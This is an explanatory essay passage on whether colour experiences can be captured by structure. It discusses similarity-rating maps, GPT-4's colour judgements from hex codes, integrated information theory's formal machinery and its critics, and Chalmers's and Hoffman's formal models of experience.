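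Language may affect how people judge the similarity of colours. Wakui (2025), in *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison*, tested speakers of English and of Himba, a language of southern Africa, on finding one odd hue among 12 otherwise similar ones. A boundary between colour categories affected performance only if the participant's own language had that boundary. Wakui suggests that people also rely on categories by default when they judge the similarity of two clearly different colours. If so, a rating for red and blue may partly reflect their different names. Kawakita and colleagues also allow that concepts may influence the ratings, and treat their maps as approximations.

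### One map or several?

A map averaged across a group can misrepresent everyone in it. If half of the participants found a certain purple closer to blue and half found it closer to red, the average would put it midway, where none of them would put it. The team said in a University of Tokyo press release that answering questions about differences between people would require matching individuals. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that this would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person.

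Some individual differences seem to be real. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers had participants compare 58 colours three at a time and built a separate map for each person. These maps helped predict judgements that were not used to build them.

*Statistical Sheaf Modeling Methods for Measuring Qualia Structures* (Dietz and Robinson, 2026) offers a possible way to test whether a single map can account for everybody's ratings. In the paper, a sheaf is a diagram that gives the possible values of each variable and the functions that link them. The simplest example is fitting a straight line to four points. The line is a hidden variable with a slope m and an intercept b, and it predicts the height of each point as mx + b. If no line passes through all four points, the data are not fully consistent with the model, and the best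 line is the one that leaves the least disagreement. The "consistency radius" extends this measure of disagreement to much more complicated diagrams. A statistical test then estimates how likely that much disagreement would be if the model were correct.

A researcher could treat a shared colour map as the hidden variable and each participant's ratings as the points. High disagreement would be a reason to stop pooling the participants. This would be a useful check because the matching method compares two finished maps without testing whether each group has one.

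Dietz and Robinson's running example is binocular rivalry, in which a person whose eyes receive incompatible images may see one image and then abruptly the other. In their model, each eye's view determines what should appear in the region that both eyes can see, and a large enough disagreement there is evidence that the two views do not come from a single scene. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues use sheaves to ask when the qualities in different parts of the visual field determine the quality of the whole. The left and right halves of an ordinary scene fit together along the middle. In a drawing of an impossible object, each part fits with its neighbours, but the parts do not form a consistent whole.

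This extends the programme beyond isolated pairs of colours, which are a small part of what anyone sees. But consistency doesn't require experience, since two security cameras with overlapping views can pass the same kind of test.

### Ratings without sight

Suppose a woman who has been blind from birth rates pairs of colour names for similarity. She has heard people call things reddish orange and argue over whether a scarf is blue or green, so she knows that red is close to orange and blue to green. If she has paid enough attention, her ratings might produce the same similarity map as sighted people's ratings, although she has never seen a colour.

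The evidence suggests that this is at least possible. In 2019, Neuroscience News reported that researchers had suggested blind and sighted people experience visual phenomena differently but share a common understanding of them. Its *color perception* page also includes a 2021 report that blind people understand colour in the same way as sighted people. Understanding colour involves more than using colour words. According to *The Enigma of Number*, blind children can use these words in familiar phrases such as "yellow banana", but so can young sighted children who cannot yet pick out an unfamiliar object by its colour.

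Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, tried the rating task on two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models hex codes, the six-character labels that specify amounts of red, green and blue on a screen, instead of showing them colours. The researchers then matched the models' ratings with the average ratings of the 426 typical viewers. GPT-4's ratings matched for 91.4% of the colours and GPT-3.5's for 11.8%.

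GPT-4's 91.4% is higher than the 51% for two groups of typical viewers, but this does not mean that it agrees with people better than they agree with one another. The human map in its comparison averaged all 426 participants, so it contained less noise than a map from 128. When the same human average is used throughout, which is fairer, the colour-blind participants matched the typical viewers on only 7.5% of the colours. Most people with red–green colour blindness see many colours, yet their map was much further from the typical one than GPT-4's was, so a high matching rate isn't a sign of having colour experience.

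Calculating distances from the hex codes seems unlikely to fully explain GPT-4's similarity ratings. Distances calculated directly from the amounts of red, green and blue matched the human map on only 5.4% of the colours, and distances in LAB, a colour space designed to reflect human vision, matched on 4.3%. The researchers conclude that the models' ratings reflect something learned from large amounts of text, or in GPT-4's case from text and images. OpenAI had not published details of its training data, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the images contributed.

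Other evidence indicates that the way people write about colours carries some information about how similar the colours look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared language models' representations of colour words with the colours' positions in a version of LAB, and found a significant correspondence. This is a weaker result than a colour-by-colour match, since human ratings also correlate well with LAB without matching it.

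If that is right, text adds another step between stimulus and report. People see colours, their descriptions preserve part of the similarity structure, and a model trained on those descriptions can recover it. The structure still comes from people who see, but a system can acquire it without having their experiences, just as the blind woman can. Her case is clearer, because she is certainly conscious and can tell us that she does not see colours, whereas people might disagree about what, if anything, a language model experiences.

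A structuralist can reply that ratings are only reports, and that what matters is the structure of the internal states behind them. The blind woman may work out her answers from remembered facts, without having internal states that are related to one another as a sighted person's colour experiences are. Kawakita and colleagues note that it is unclear whether GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do, and that they had no access to the relevant representations. The reply is reasonable, but it means that similarity judgements alone cannot show whether a map describes someone's experiences or only her knowledge. We also have to know how she produces the ratings.

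### The Newman problem

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that physics reveals only the structure of the world. A similar objection applies to the view that a quale is only a position in a structure.

Suppose someone says that a person has three colour experiences, and that some relation holds between two of them but not between either of those and the third. Red, orange and blue fit this pattern, but so do any three things, such as a teapot, a bicycle and a cloud. In logic, a relation can be any list of pairs, so we can list the teapot with the bicycle and leave out the cloud. We therefore learn only that the person has three colour experiences.

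More detailed similarity judgements don't help show what an experience is like. If we assign a colour to each of 93 barometers and define the "distance" between two barometers as the average human rating for their colours, the barometers have exactly the structure of the human colour map.

This problem doesn't affect Kawakita and colleagues' experiments, because they measure one particular relation, the dissimilarity that people report. Two groups' ratings can fail to match, as those of typical and colour-blind viewers did. But anyone who goes further and says that the structure is all there is to the experiences does face the problem, and has to specify which relation they mean.

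She could mean similarity in how the colours look. That rules out the barometers, but it uses the idea of how things look, which is what she set out to explain. She could instead mean a tendency to judge the colours similar. This avoids the circularity, but a blind person who knows enough about colours can have the same tendency.

A better option is to require that the states be causally related. Perhaps the brain state for red makes the state for orange more likely and suppresses the state for green. An experimenter could test this by triggering one state and watching the others, much as Ay and Polani's measure requires. The barometers would fail this test, since changing the reading on one doesn't affect the others on the list. But the structuralist then relies on causal facts that a table of similarity ratings doesn't contain.

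Kawakita and colleagues also suggest comparing experiences across the senses, for instance by asking which colour a musical note resembles. The more relations researchers include, the more precisely they can identify each experience. This might help distinguish the agent that confuses red with orange from the one that confuses lemon with lime, because red and lemon may differ in how they compare with the sound of a trumpet. Adding relations doesn't solve Newman's problem, however, because we can copy the larger table onto a larger collection of barometers.

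Hendren and colleagues offer a different reply, based on integrated information theory. As Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) explain in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, the theory holds that an experience feels as it does because of its own internal structure, not because of how it compares with anything else. On this view, red resembles orange because the structures of the two experiences are alike. The similarities people report would then depend on what each experience is like, so they would not be an arbitrary list.

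### From ratings to the brain

For this reply to work, the theory has to describe the internal structure of red. Its supporters usually begin by examining an experience and dividing it into parts. They can do this with the visual field, which has regions that overlap and contain one another, but red seems to have no parts. Hendren and colleagues therefore propose to infer its structure from the ratings.

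They suspect that each colour experience depends on a small, densely connected group of cells in the visual cortex. In principle, a researcher could calculate the causal structure of each group and measure how similar the structures are. If the theory is correct, the structure for red should be closer to the one for orange than to the one for blue, and the similarities among all the structures should reproduce the map obtained from people's ratings. Researchers might compare the structures using Gromov–Wasserstein matching, but it handles only pairwise distances and would need extending for relations among three or more parts.

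So far this is a proposal. Hendren and colleagues call the structure of a colour "a placeholder for now". They acknowledge that researchers know too little about the relevant cells and that the calculations are very demanding. In the meantime, they suggest searching recordings of brain activity for simpler patterns that could stand in for the full causal structures.

The proposal also risks using the same evidence twice. Two of these causal structures could be alike in one respect and different in another, for example similar in what corresponds to brightness but not in what corresponds to hue. Hendren and colleagues would use the colour map to choose the respect in which the structures' similarities match people's ratings. The match would then not be much evidence for the theory, because they chose that respect to produce it. They could address this by using some of the colours to choose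 the respect and then predicting the ratings for the rest.

Tastes might provide a stricter test than colours. Everyone knows that people will judge red to be more like orange than blue, but it is less obvious whether most people would find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white. If researchers could predict the answer from measurements of the brain before asking anyone, they would have good evidence that they had found the source of the similarities. They would still have to explain why a person with that brain structure experiences any taste at all.

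## Does integrated information specify the quality of an experience?

Integrated information theory is meant to explain both why a brain has experiences and why each of them feels the way it does. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), Giulio Tononi proposed that consciousness is a system's capacity to integrate information. He and his colleagues have revised the mathematics several times since, but they still hold that an experience depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, and that stimuli matter only through the changes they make to those parts.

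### A million separate sensors

Suppose a person and a photodiode, a simple light sensor, face a screen that is sometimes on and sometimes off. The photodiode has only two possible readings, so when the screen lights up, it rules out one alternative and generates 1 bit of information. The person rules out far more alternatives, including a blue screen, a checkerboard and every frame of every film, with or without sound. In *Qualia: The Geometry of Integrated Information*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2009) think this is why the person sees light and the photodiode presumably sees nothing.

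Integrated information depends on how a system's parts affect one another, as well as on how many states the system can enter. If only the number of states mattered, a digital camera should have vivid experiences. An idealised chip with a million on-off photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* points out that it would enter a different one for every frame of every film ever made. But the photodiodes do not affect one another, so they would perform exactly as before if someone cut the chip into a million pieces. The theory therefore treats the chip as a million systems with 1 bit each. By contrast, Balduzzi and Tononi interpret cutting the 200 million fibres that join the two halves of a human brain as splitting one consciousness into two.

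The camera is a problem for accounts based on input statistics. Neighbouring photodiodes usually give similar readings, so the method that Olsson and colleagues used on their robot dog could recover the layout of the chip. But those correlations come from the scene and would be the same if the photodiodes were in separate boxes. To find out whether a system integrates information, a researcher has to change some of its parts and see how the others change, as in Ay and Polani's measure of causal flow.

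*The Problem with Phi* objects that only Tononi's intuition supports the idea that what a system rules out matters to consciousness. A camera also differs from a person in ways other than integration. Tye, for example, could say that it has no beliefs or desires for its states to affect. If we agree that the camera is unconscious, the example shows that having many distinguishable states is not enough for experience, but not that the camera is unconscious because it lacks integration.

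Lopez and Montemayor (2025), in *The Integrated Information Theory Needs Attention*, object that the theory neglects the environment. Seeing a room usually seems more detailed than imagining one, plausibly because the room supplies the detail. Lopez and Montemayor doubt that the theory can account for this difference, because it counts only a system's effects on itself, and they argue that it needs a theory of attention. A defender can reply that light from the room puts the brain into a state with a richer internal structure, though this would have to be shown by calculation. The theory does have an advantage in explaining dreams, because when someone asleep in a dark room dreams of a red door, the relevant structure is inside her.

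### A quale as a shape

Balduzzi and Tononi use "quale" for a whole experience instead of a single quality such as red. They represent an experience as a shape in a space with one axis for each possible state of the system. A point in this space is a probability distribution over the states the system could have been in one step earlier.

Two on-off units have four possible states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, so their space has four axes. Suppose the first unit is a light sensor and the second is a detector that copies it. Before we take the wiring into account, every earlier state is equally likely, which gives the point (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Now suppose the detector is on. Given the wiring, the sensor must have been on a step earlier, but the detector itself could have been on or off. This gives the point (0, 0, ½, ½). The quale is an arrow from the first point to the second, and its length is the relative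 entropy between them:

D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

Here q is the old distribution and p the new one, and the length is 1 bit.

A larger system has many sets of connections, which Balduzzi and Tononi call submechanisms. For each one, the modeller replaces all the other connections with noise and works out what the system's present state then implies about its previous state. The result is a point. An arrow runs from one point to another when the second point's set contains every connection in the first point's set and at least one more. The points and arrows together make up the quale. In one of their examples, which has four units and nine connections, the space has 16 axes and the quale has 399 points.

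Connections can specify more together than separately. An AND gate turns on only if both of its inputs were on. If the gate is off, one connection by itself implies only that its input was probably off, which is 0.08 bits of information. Together, the two connections imply that the inputs were not both on, which is 0.42 bits, or 0.25 bits more than the sum of the separate contributions. Balduzzi and Tononi call this excess "entanglement" and suggest that densely entangled regions of the shape correspond to the different senses. A quality that seems to have no parts, such as red or an itch, would be a region with no denser region inside it.

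The amount of consciousness, Φ, is the height of the shape. To find it, the modeller divides the system into parts in the way that loses the least information, then measures how far the distribution for the whole differs from the one the parts specify independently. The four-unit example specifies its previous state exactly, which gives 4 bits of information, and its Φ is 2 bits. Two separate pairs of units can also specify 4 bits, but the pairs account for all of it independently, so Φ for the four units together is zero. They have two small qualia and no larger one. By the same reasoning, a camera chip has no experience as a whole, but each of its photodiodes has a minimal one if it consists of a sensor and a detector.

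If we replace the light sensor with a temperature sensor, the arrow stays the same, so the theory implies that the two devices have the same experience. An AND gate that is off also has the same quale as an OR gate that is on, because swapping the labels "on" and "off" turns one into the other. An agent that senses lights and another that senses smells would have the same experiences if their internal mechanisms had the same causal structure. Balduzzi and Tononi think that such coincidences are extremely unlikely in systems as complicated as animals.

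The shape depends on wiring as well as activity. In one example, two detectors receive identical connections from four sensors and respond in the same way to red, white and rosé wine, so all three wines produce the same quale. After learning removes three connections, each wine produces a different quale, and this can happen even when both detectors fire as they did before. If something similar happened to Chase as he became a more sophisticated coffee drinker, the theory implies that his coffee no longer tastes the same to him, even if he says it does.

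Silent units also count, because a unit's silence rules out earlier states that would have made it fire. Disabling a silent neuron leaves the pattern of activity the same but changes the shape, so the experience should change too. This prediction is distinctive because many theories treat a silent neuron as contributing nothing.

### Causes, effects and relations

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) set out version 3.0 of integrated information theory, which has started from axioms about experience ever since. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) begins with the axiom that experience exists, then presents five properties as true of every conceivable experience: it exists for its subject, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite limits and has a structure. The paper translates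 each property into a requirement on a physical system's causes and effects.

Version 4.0 no longer uses the 2009 space. Where the old construction asked only what a state implies about the past, the new one also asks what it implies about the future. It considers one particular cause and one particular effect instead of a whole probability distribution. For a present state s and a possible next state s′, the published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* defines intrinsic information as

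ii(s, s′) = p(s′|s) log₂ [ p(s′|s) / p(s′) ]

The denominator, p(s′), is the probability of s′ averaged over all possible present states, each weighted equally. It does not depend on how often those states actually occur, so the statistics of an agent's inputs matter only if they change its wiring or its present state.

The factor in front of the logarithm distinguishes the measure from Shannon's. Suppose a state makes one of four successors certain, when all four would otherwise be equally likely. The intrinsic information is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 "ibits", the theory's unit of measure. If we add an element that behaves at random to the system, there are eight possible successors, and two of them each have a probability of ½. The logarithm is still 2, but multiplying it by ½ gives 1 ibit. Mutual information would stay at 2 bits.

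To measure integration, the modeller cuts connections, replaces their signals with noise and recalculates the probability of the effect. The loss is

φ = p(s′|s) log₂ [ p(s′|s) / p_cut(s′|s) ]

or zero if the cut makes the effect more likely. A similar formula applies to the cause. The system's integrated information, φₛ, is the smaller of the two losses for the cut that makes the least difference relative to the number of connections it affects.

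We can work through the calculation with two units, A and B, that copy each other at every step. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* calls this system a photodiode, although here signals run both ways. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will certainly be off and B on, a state that would have a probability of ¼ by chance. The intrinsic information is therefore 2 ibits. Cutting the connection from B to A lowers the probability of the effect to ½ and loses 1 ibit. Cutting both connections lowers it to ¼ and loses 2 ibits. Both cuts lose 1 ibit per connection, and the theory's rule for ties is to choose the larger total loss. The cause side gives the same figures, so φₛ is 2 ibits.

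If A received nothing from B, cutting the connection from B to A would change nothing, and φₛ would be zero. The sensor and detector that had a quale of 1 bit in 2009 therefore have no experience under version 4.0, and neither does any other system in which signals only move forward.

Next, the modeller finds the system's "distinctions". A distinction is a cause and an effect that a unit or group of units specifies and that its parts do not account for separately. In our example, A is on because B was on, and it will turn B on at the next step. This distinction has 1 ibit of integrated information. B similarly specifies that A was off and will be off, which is a second distinction of 1 ibit. The pair AB specifies nothing beyond what A and B specify separately, so it adds no distinction.

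When the causes or effects of distinctions overlap on the same unit in the same state, they form a "relation". A's cause and effect both concern B being on, and this overlap adds 1 ibit. B's cause and effect overlap in the same way and add another. A's distinction and B's don't overlap because they concern different units.

In version 4.0, Φ is the sum of these values:

Φ = Σ φ(distinctions) + Σ φ(relations)

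For this system, Φ is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 ibits. Φ measures how much consciousness there is. The theory calls the arrangement of distinctions and relations a Φ-structure, and this structure is supposed to be what the experience is like.

The paper's example shows how the theory determines which units belong to a conscious system. Three units, A, B and C, respond to one another with some randomness. In the state considered, φₛ is 0.04 for A alone, 0.17 for A and B together and 0.13 for all three. According to the theory, only the system with the highest φₛ among overlapping systems is conscious, so A and B form a conscious system that excludes C. Unlike our copying pair, A and B also specify a third distinction together. Its cause and effect overlap with those of A's distinction, because all of them specify that B is off.

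This procedure quickly becomes impossible for larger systems. A group of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 subsets that might specify a distinction, which is 3 for two units and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Nobody has calculated a Φ-structure for a human brain, or for any part of one large enough to support vision.

### Why space feels extended

According to version 4.0, an experience is identical to its Φ-structure, and every feature of the experience must match a feature of the structure. Supporters have worked this out in most detail for the experience of space, in an account that Andrew Haun and Tononi published in 2019. Grasso and colleagues summarise that account and extend it to time and objects.

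Someone looking at a blank page can pick out regions of any size. Haun and Tononi call these regions spots and argue that they feel spatial because of how they relate to one another. One spot can include another, two spots can overlap in a smaller spot, and two overlapping spots can fuse into a larger one that covers both and nothing else. Without inclusion, each spot would feel like a point. Without overlap, spots would have no definite distance between them, and without fusion, space would feel fragmented.

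A row of units A to G, each connected to its neighbours in both directions, can have a causal structure with the same relations. The group CDE specifies a cause and an effect over its own units, and BCD does the same over its own. These two distinctions overlap on CD, and BCDE includes both and nothing more. A grid has the same relations in two dimensions, and parts of the visual cortex are connected roughly like a grid. For the flow of time, the theory uses rows whose connections run in a preferred direction, so that causes and effects fall on different units.

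This account explains more than a correlation between a brain area and an experience would. It gives reasons why a grid should go with the feeling of space, and it implies that specific changes to the grid should change specific features of that feeling. Because the relations in the grid have to be causal, the theory also avoids Newman's objection.

But the match between the two structures does not show that they are identical. Someone could accept that felt space and the visual cortex both have these relations and still ask why the cortical relations are felt. Supporters answer that the identity is a hypothesis, which they justify by how much it explains, much as chemists justify hypotheses about molecules. If so, the case for it depends on how well it explains many kinds of experience.

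Colour is a harder case, because red seems to have no parts. Grasso and colleagues argue that if the identity holds for space, time and objects, it should also hold for qualities that seem to have no structure. This is the weakest step in their argument, because space already looked like the kind of quality most open to a structural account. Success there would do little to persuade anyone who doubts that such an account can explain red. Grasso and colleagues themselves regard the account of colour as a proof of concept.

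### The same behaviour without the loops

Suppose a device receives a flash or no flash at each of ten steps and then reports whether the number of flashes was odd or even. It could use a loop that stores the answer so far and reverses it at every flash. It could instead use ten units in a row, each of which receives the previous unit's answer and one of the ten signals, then passes on an updated answer. Both designs give the same report for every sequence, but signals in the second only move forward, so its φₛ is zero.

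In *The unfolding argument* (2019), Adrien Doerig and colleagues apply this idea to integrated information theory. Over any limited period, a feed-forward network can reproduce the inputs and outputs of a network with loops, though it may need far more units. We could in principle replace a person's brain with such a network, and she would still describe the taste of coffee and complain of headaches. According to the theory, she would feel nothing. But scientists study experience through what people say and do, and no such experiment could reveal the difference. Doerig and his colleagues conclude that theories of this type are either false or untestable.

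Supporters accept that the two networks behave alike but deny that they must have the same experiences. Albantakis and colleagues say that the theory concerns what consciousness is, and that input and output show only what it does. In a 2020 reply, Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Haun objected that the argument assumes behaviourism or functionalism. They recommend testing the theory on people, who know that they are conscious and can report what they experience. If it does well in those tests, scientists can extend it to systems whose reports they have less reason to trust.

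One line of evidence fits this strategy. When researchers stimulate the cortex directly, the response is complex in people who are awake or dreaming and much simpler in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia. The theory predicts this, and doctors can use the complexity of the response to assess unresponsive patients. But this complexity is not a measurement of Φ, and other theories that require a well-connected cortex can also explain the result. The evidence also concerns whether someone is conscious, and has little to do with what her experience is like.

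The unfolding argument doesn't show that the theory is false, because a theory can be well supported by cases we can check and still make claims about cases we can't. But a functionalist could accept all the human evidence and say that integration matters only because human brains need it to do what they do. Grasso and colleagues predict that changing causal structure should change experience even when activity and behaviour stay comparable. If "behaviour" includes everything the person says about her experience, no report could confirm the change. If it doesn't, her reports could reveal the change, but the functionalist could then attribute it to a difference in function.

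### A conscious grid

In a 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not an Integrated Information Theorist*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that very simple systems can have a high Φ. Some of his examples do little more than the arithmetic used in error-correcting codes, and another is just a large square grid of identical logic gates. Cutting a grid of 10,000 gates down the middle separates 100 neighbouring pairs, and cutting a grid of a million gates separates 1,000. A large enough grid could therefore have a higher Φ than a human brain, although it does nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Aaronson considered this enough to refute the theory, since a theory of consciousness should at least get the clear cases right.

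Tononi accepted the consequence. He told Aaronson to stare at a blank wall, arguing that seeing an empty expanse is also an experience and that grids in the cortex are a good candidate for producing it. He also warned against relying on intuition about which systems are conscious. Few people would have guessed that the cerebellum contributes little or nothing to experience, since it has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex.

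Evidence can overturn our intuitions about the cerebellum, because people with severe damage to it can tell us that they are still conscious. We have no comparable evidence for a grid of logic gates. Tononi's reply also weakens his own starting point, because if we shouldn't trust our intuition that the grid is unconscious, it is hard to see why we should trust our intuition that the camera is unconscious. The theory then has to rest on its axioms and its success with human brains.

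The axioms do not settle the matter either. Someone can agree that every experience is a single whole without accepting that its physical basis must have the highest φₛ among overlapping systems. Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from axioms to physical requirements as an inference to a good explanation, so they do not claim to have deduced those requirements.

### The adversarial test

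In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, published *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with an important role for the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory predicts that areas towards the back should be enough for consciousness. The two sides agreed on their predictions in advance, and researchers aligned with neither theory then collected the data.

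The 256 participants looked at images of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull. Integrated information theory made three main predictions. Researchers should be able to identify what a person was seeing from activity at the back of the brain, and adding prefrontal activity should not improve their accuracy. The activity at the back should last as long as the image did. Visual areas there should also stay synchronised with one another throughout, because on this theory the experience depends on their connections.

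The first two predictions did fairly well. Some areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image was visible, and prefrontal activity added little to what the researchers could infer from activity at the back. But they did not find the lasting synchrony, and the consortium considered its absence a challenge to the claim that connections within this region specify experience. The researchers also generally did not find the burst of prefrontal activity that the workspace theory predicted when the image disappeared. Lopez and Montemayor describe the project as "substantial confirmation" of several of integrated information theory's predictions, but they rely on an early report from 2023, and the published conclusions are more mixed.

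Tononi and his allies replied that the results support the theory's main claim about the back of the brain, and that the electrodes were too sparse to detect the synchrony reliably. Sparse coverage is a reasonable explanation, since electrode positions depend on each patient's medical needs. But they had agreed to the test in advance, and a success would have counted in the theory's favour, so the failed prediction should count at least somewhat against it.

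Even if all three predictions had been confirmed, the experiment would have provided little evidence about the quality of experience. It tested where activity occurs and how long it lasts, and a theory that did not identify experience with causal structure could have made the same predictions. Nobody compared the structure that a face produces in the brain with what seeing the face is like.

Another collaboration, INTREPID, is testing claims closer to this question. The theory predicts that when damage to the visual cortex leaves a blind area, the space around it should seem warped, as if someone had cut out a piece and sewn the edges together. It also predicts that disabling silent neurons should change how extended space feels, but leaving them silent and able to fire should not. The second prediction is the better test because the pattern of activity can be the same in both conditions.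 However, neurons that can still fire may do so when a person tries to judge a distance, so the experimenters will need to show that a difference in her judgement reflects how the space looked to her and not how her brain worked out the answer.

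## Do formal models that contain qualia explain them or assume them?

Integrated information theory tries to work out what an experience is like from a system's causal structure. Other formal models include a separate element for experience, which may be a set of states, a quantity or a defined term. Suppose a theorist wants her model of Chase, the coffee taster, to include how the coffee tastes to him. She could stipulate the taste by adding a law that whenever his brain is in state m, he has experience q. She could define "taste" as whatever state leads him to recognise the blend and to like or dislike it. Or she could derive the taste by showing, from premises that don't mention experience, that anything built like Chase must taste something.

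Only the derivation would persuade someone who doubted that Chase tastes anything. But a stipulated law may still be true, and a definition may pick out exactly what people already meant.

### A basic law for experience

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, David Chalmers openly assumes that experience exists instead of deriving it. He argues that the physical facts don't imply that there is any experience, so a theory of consciousness should treat experience as fundamental. Physicists did something similar in the nineteenth century when mechanical explanations of electromagnetism failed. They added charge and electromagnetic forces to their list of basic things, with laws relating them to everything else. Chalmers points out that physics doesn't explain why there is matter at all, and that people don't count this against theories of matter.

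David Chalmers's candidate for a basic law is the double-aspect principle, that information, or at least some of it, has both a physical aspect and a phenomenal one. An "information space" is a set of states that are similar or different to various degrees. A physical system realises such a space if the differences between its states lead to different effects further along some causal path. According to the principle, experiences can realise the same space. Colour vision is his main example. The visual system analyses light along three axes, and the colours people experience also vary in three ways, in hue, saturation and intensity.

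In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) applies the idea that all information has a phenomenal aspect to a thermostat with three states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action. If the idea is right, the thermostat has three different experiences. He compares them to seeing only black, only white or only grey, but warns that even this credits the thermostat with too much. The idea does not specify what any of the experiences is like, and it would hold equally well if the experiences that go with heating and cooling were swapped.

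The principle also doesn't specify which information counts. If all information has a phenomenal aspect, then some experience accompanies the information behind blindsight patients' correct guesses, although the patients insist they see nothing. We could restrict the principle to information available for controlling behaviour and speech, which would give the expected answer for blindsight, but we would be adding the restriction to fit the case. Chalmers acknowledges that without some such restriction, his principle doesn't predict that the structure of a person's experience will match the information available to her. The psychologist Max Velmans, who holds a similar dual-aspect view, argues that not all information has a phenomenal aspect. Chalmers leaves the question open.

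He does think the unrestricted version is less absurd than it sounds. A mouse can make many visual distinctions, and it seems natural to suppose that it experiences many differences. Fish and slugs make fewer distinctions. He sees no obvious point at which experience should stop as systems get simpler, and the simplest system that senses and responds might naturally have the simplest experience. He says that anyone who calls this crazy should explain what a thermostat lacks.

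Some theories of experience offer reasons to deny that a thermostat has any. Tye could say that it has no beliefs or desires, and a supporter of integrated information theory could say that signals inside it only move forward. Chalmers could reply that neither is obviously necessary for experience. That is fair, but a smooth scale from mice to thermostats doesn't show that experience extends all the way down it. Many abilities depend on a mechanism that simpler systems lack, even when each system on the scale differs only slightly from the next.

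If even the simplest information processing involves experience, we also need to explain how the simple experiences of a brain's many small parts add up to one person's view of a room. Philosophers call this the combination problem. Gabora (2002), in *Amplifying Phenomenal Information*, suggests that a thing is conscious to the extent that it amplifies information within itself. Her simplest example is a transparent sphere that bends light more than air does. Light enters more easily than it leaves, so some of it stays inside, reflecting and combining with other light. If the double-aspect theory is true, she argues, trapping information intensifies the experience that goes with it.

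This might explain why there is more experience in some places than in others, but not why the experiences in one place should belong to a single subject. A camera chip holds a million photodiodes close together, and packing them closer would not obviously unite them. Gabora then discusses living things, whose parts sustain one another through networks of chemical reactions. This kind of unity is more promising, but it is still physical, and a further law would have to link it to unity of experience.

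The comparison with electromagnetism also has a limit. Anyone with the right equipment can measure the forces that laws about charge predict, but only the subject can observe what a law about experience predicts, so other people have to rely on her reports. Chalmers accepts that this rules out conclusive tests. He would judge rival laws by their simplicity, their fit with other theories and whether they match what each of us knows from our own case. He also argues in favour of his principle that the same information states seem to explain why people judge their experiences to be mysterious. Even so, he describes the principle as more of an idea than a theory.

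Chalmers adds a more ambitious speculation. Physics describes a particle by how it affects other things, and describes those things in the same way, without specifying what any of them is like in itself. He suggests that their intrinsic nature may be phenomenal. Experience would then be what physical causes and effects ultimately consist of, rather than something extra that has no effects. He thinks scientists developing a theory can probably ignore this idea.

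### Starting with conscious agents

Hoffman and Prakash (2014), in *Objects of consciousness*, begin with experience and try to recover the physical world from it. They do this partly because, in computer simulations of evolution, perception tuned to survival usually beats perception tuned to the truth. Too little salt kills an animal and so does too much, so a sense that registers whether the amount is good for the animal may help it more than one that registers the true amount. Hoffman and Prakash compare perceived objects to icons on a computer screen. A blue rectangular icon helps someone find a file, though the file is neither blue nor rectangular. They think neurons are icons too, and conclude that neurons can't produce experience.

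They define a conscious agent as a list of six things:

C = (X, G, P, D, A, N)

X is the set of the agent's possible experiences, and G is the set of its possible actions. P gives the probability of each experience for each state of the world, D the probability of each action for each experience, and A the probability of each new state of the world for each action. N counts how many times the agent has gone through this loop of experience, action and change in the world. P, D and A are channels in Shannon's sense.

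The agent with the coloured lights fits this definition. Let X contain r, o and b, and let the sensor's error rates determine P. D could be a rule that presses one button in states r and o and another in state b, and A could describe how the buttons change the lamp. A few cheap components would be enough to build it. The only reason to call r, o and b experiences is that the definition uses that word for the members of X.

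X is a measurable space, which means a set together with a list of the subsets that can have probabilities. For r, o and b, the list can include all eight subsets, such as "r or o". Three things that aren't experiences could form the same kind of space. The space doesn't contain distances, so X by itself leaves out the fact that red looks more like orange than like blue. Hoffman and Prakash chose such a bare structure because they didn't want to rule out any kind of experience in advance. A modeller can add distances for particular agents, but these would raise the same problem as the quality spaces that psychologists build from ratings.

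Hoffman and Prakash compare their proposal to Alan Turing's account of computation. Turing described a simple imaginary machine, and he and others conjectured that it could carry out any step-by-step calculation. Nobody can prove the conjecture, but a single counterexample would refute it, and nobody has found one. Their "conscious agent thesis" similarly claims that conscious agents, alone or in combination, can represent every property of consciousness. The parallel is weaker than it looks because people largely agree on what counts as a calculation, and would therefore recognise a counterexample, but agree less on what counts as a property of consciousness. Hoffman and Prakash also note that conscious agents can be linked to form a universal computer. The formalism can therefore represent anything a computer can calculate, whether or not it involves experience, so its success in representing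 consciousness would not be surprising.

They have a more direct answer to the question of what makes X a set of experiences. They propose that the world consists entirely of conscious agents, a hypothesis they call conscious realism. In the simplest case there are just two agents, and each one's actions are the other's perceptions:

P₁ = A₂ and P₂ = A₁

The agent then experiences the action of one or more other agents, rather than an unconscious lamp on the far side of its sensor. If this is right, nobody has to explain how some states come to be felt and others don't, because the world contains only agents that have experiences.

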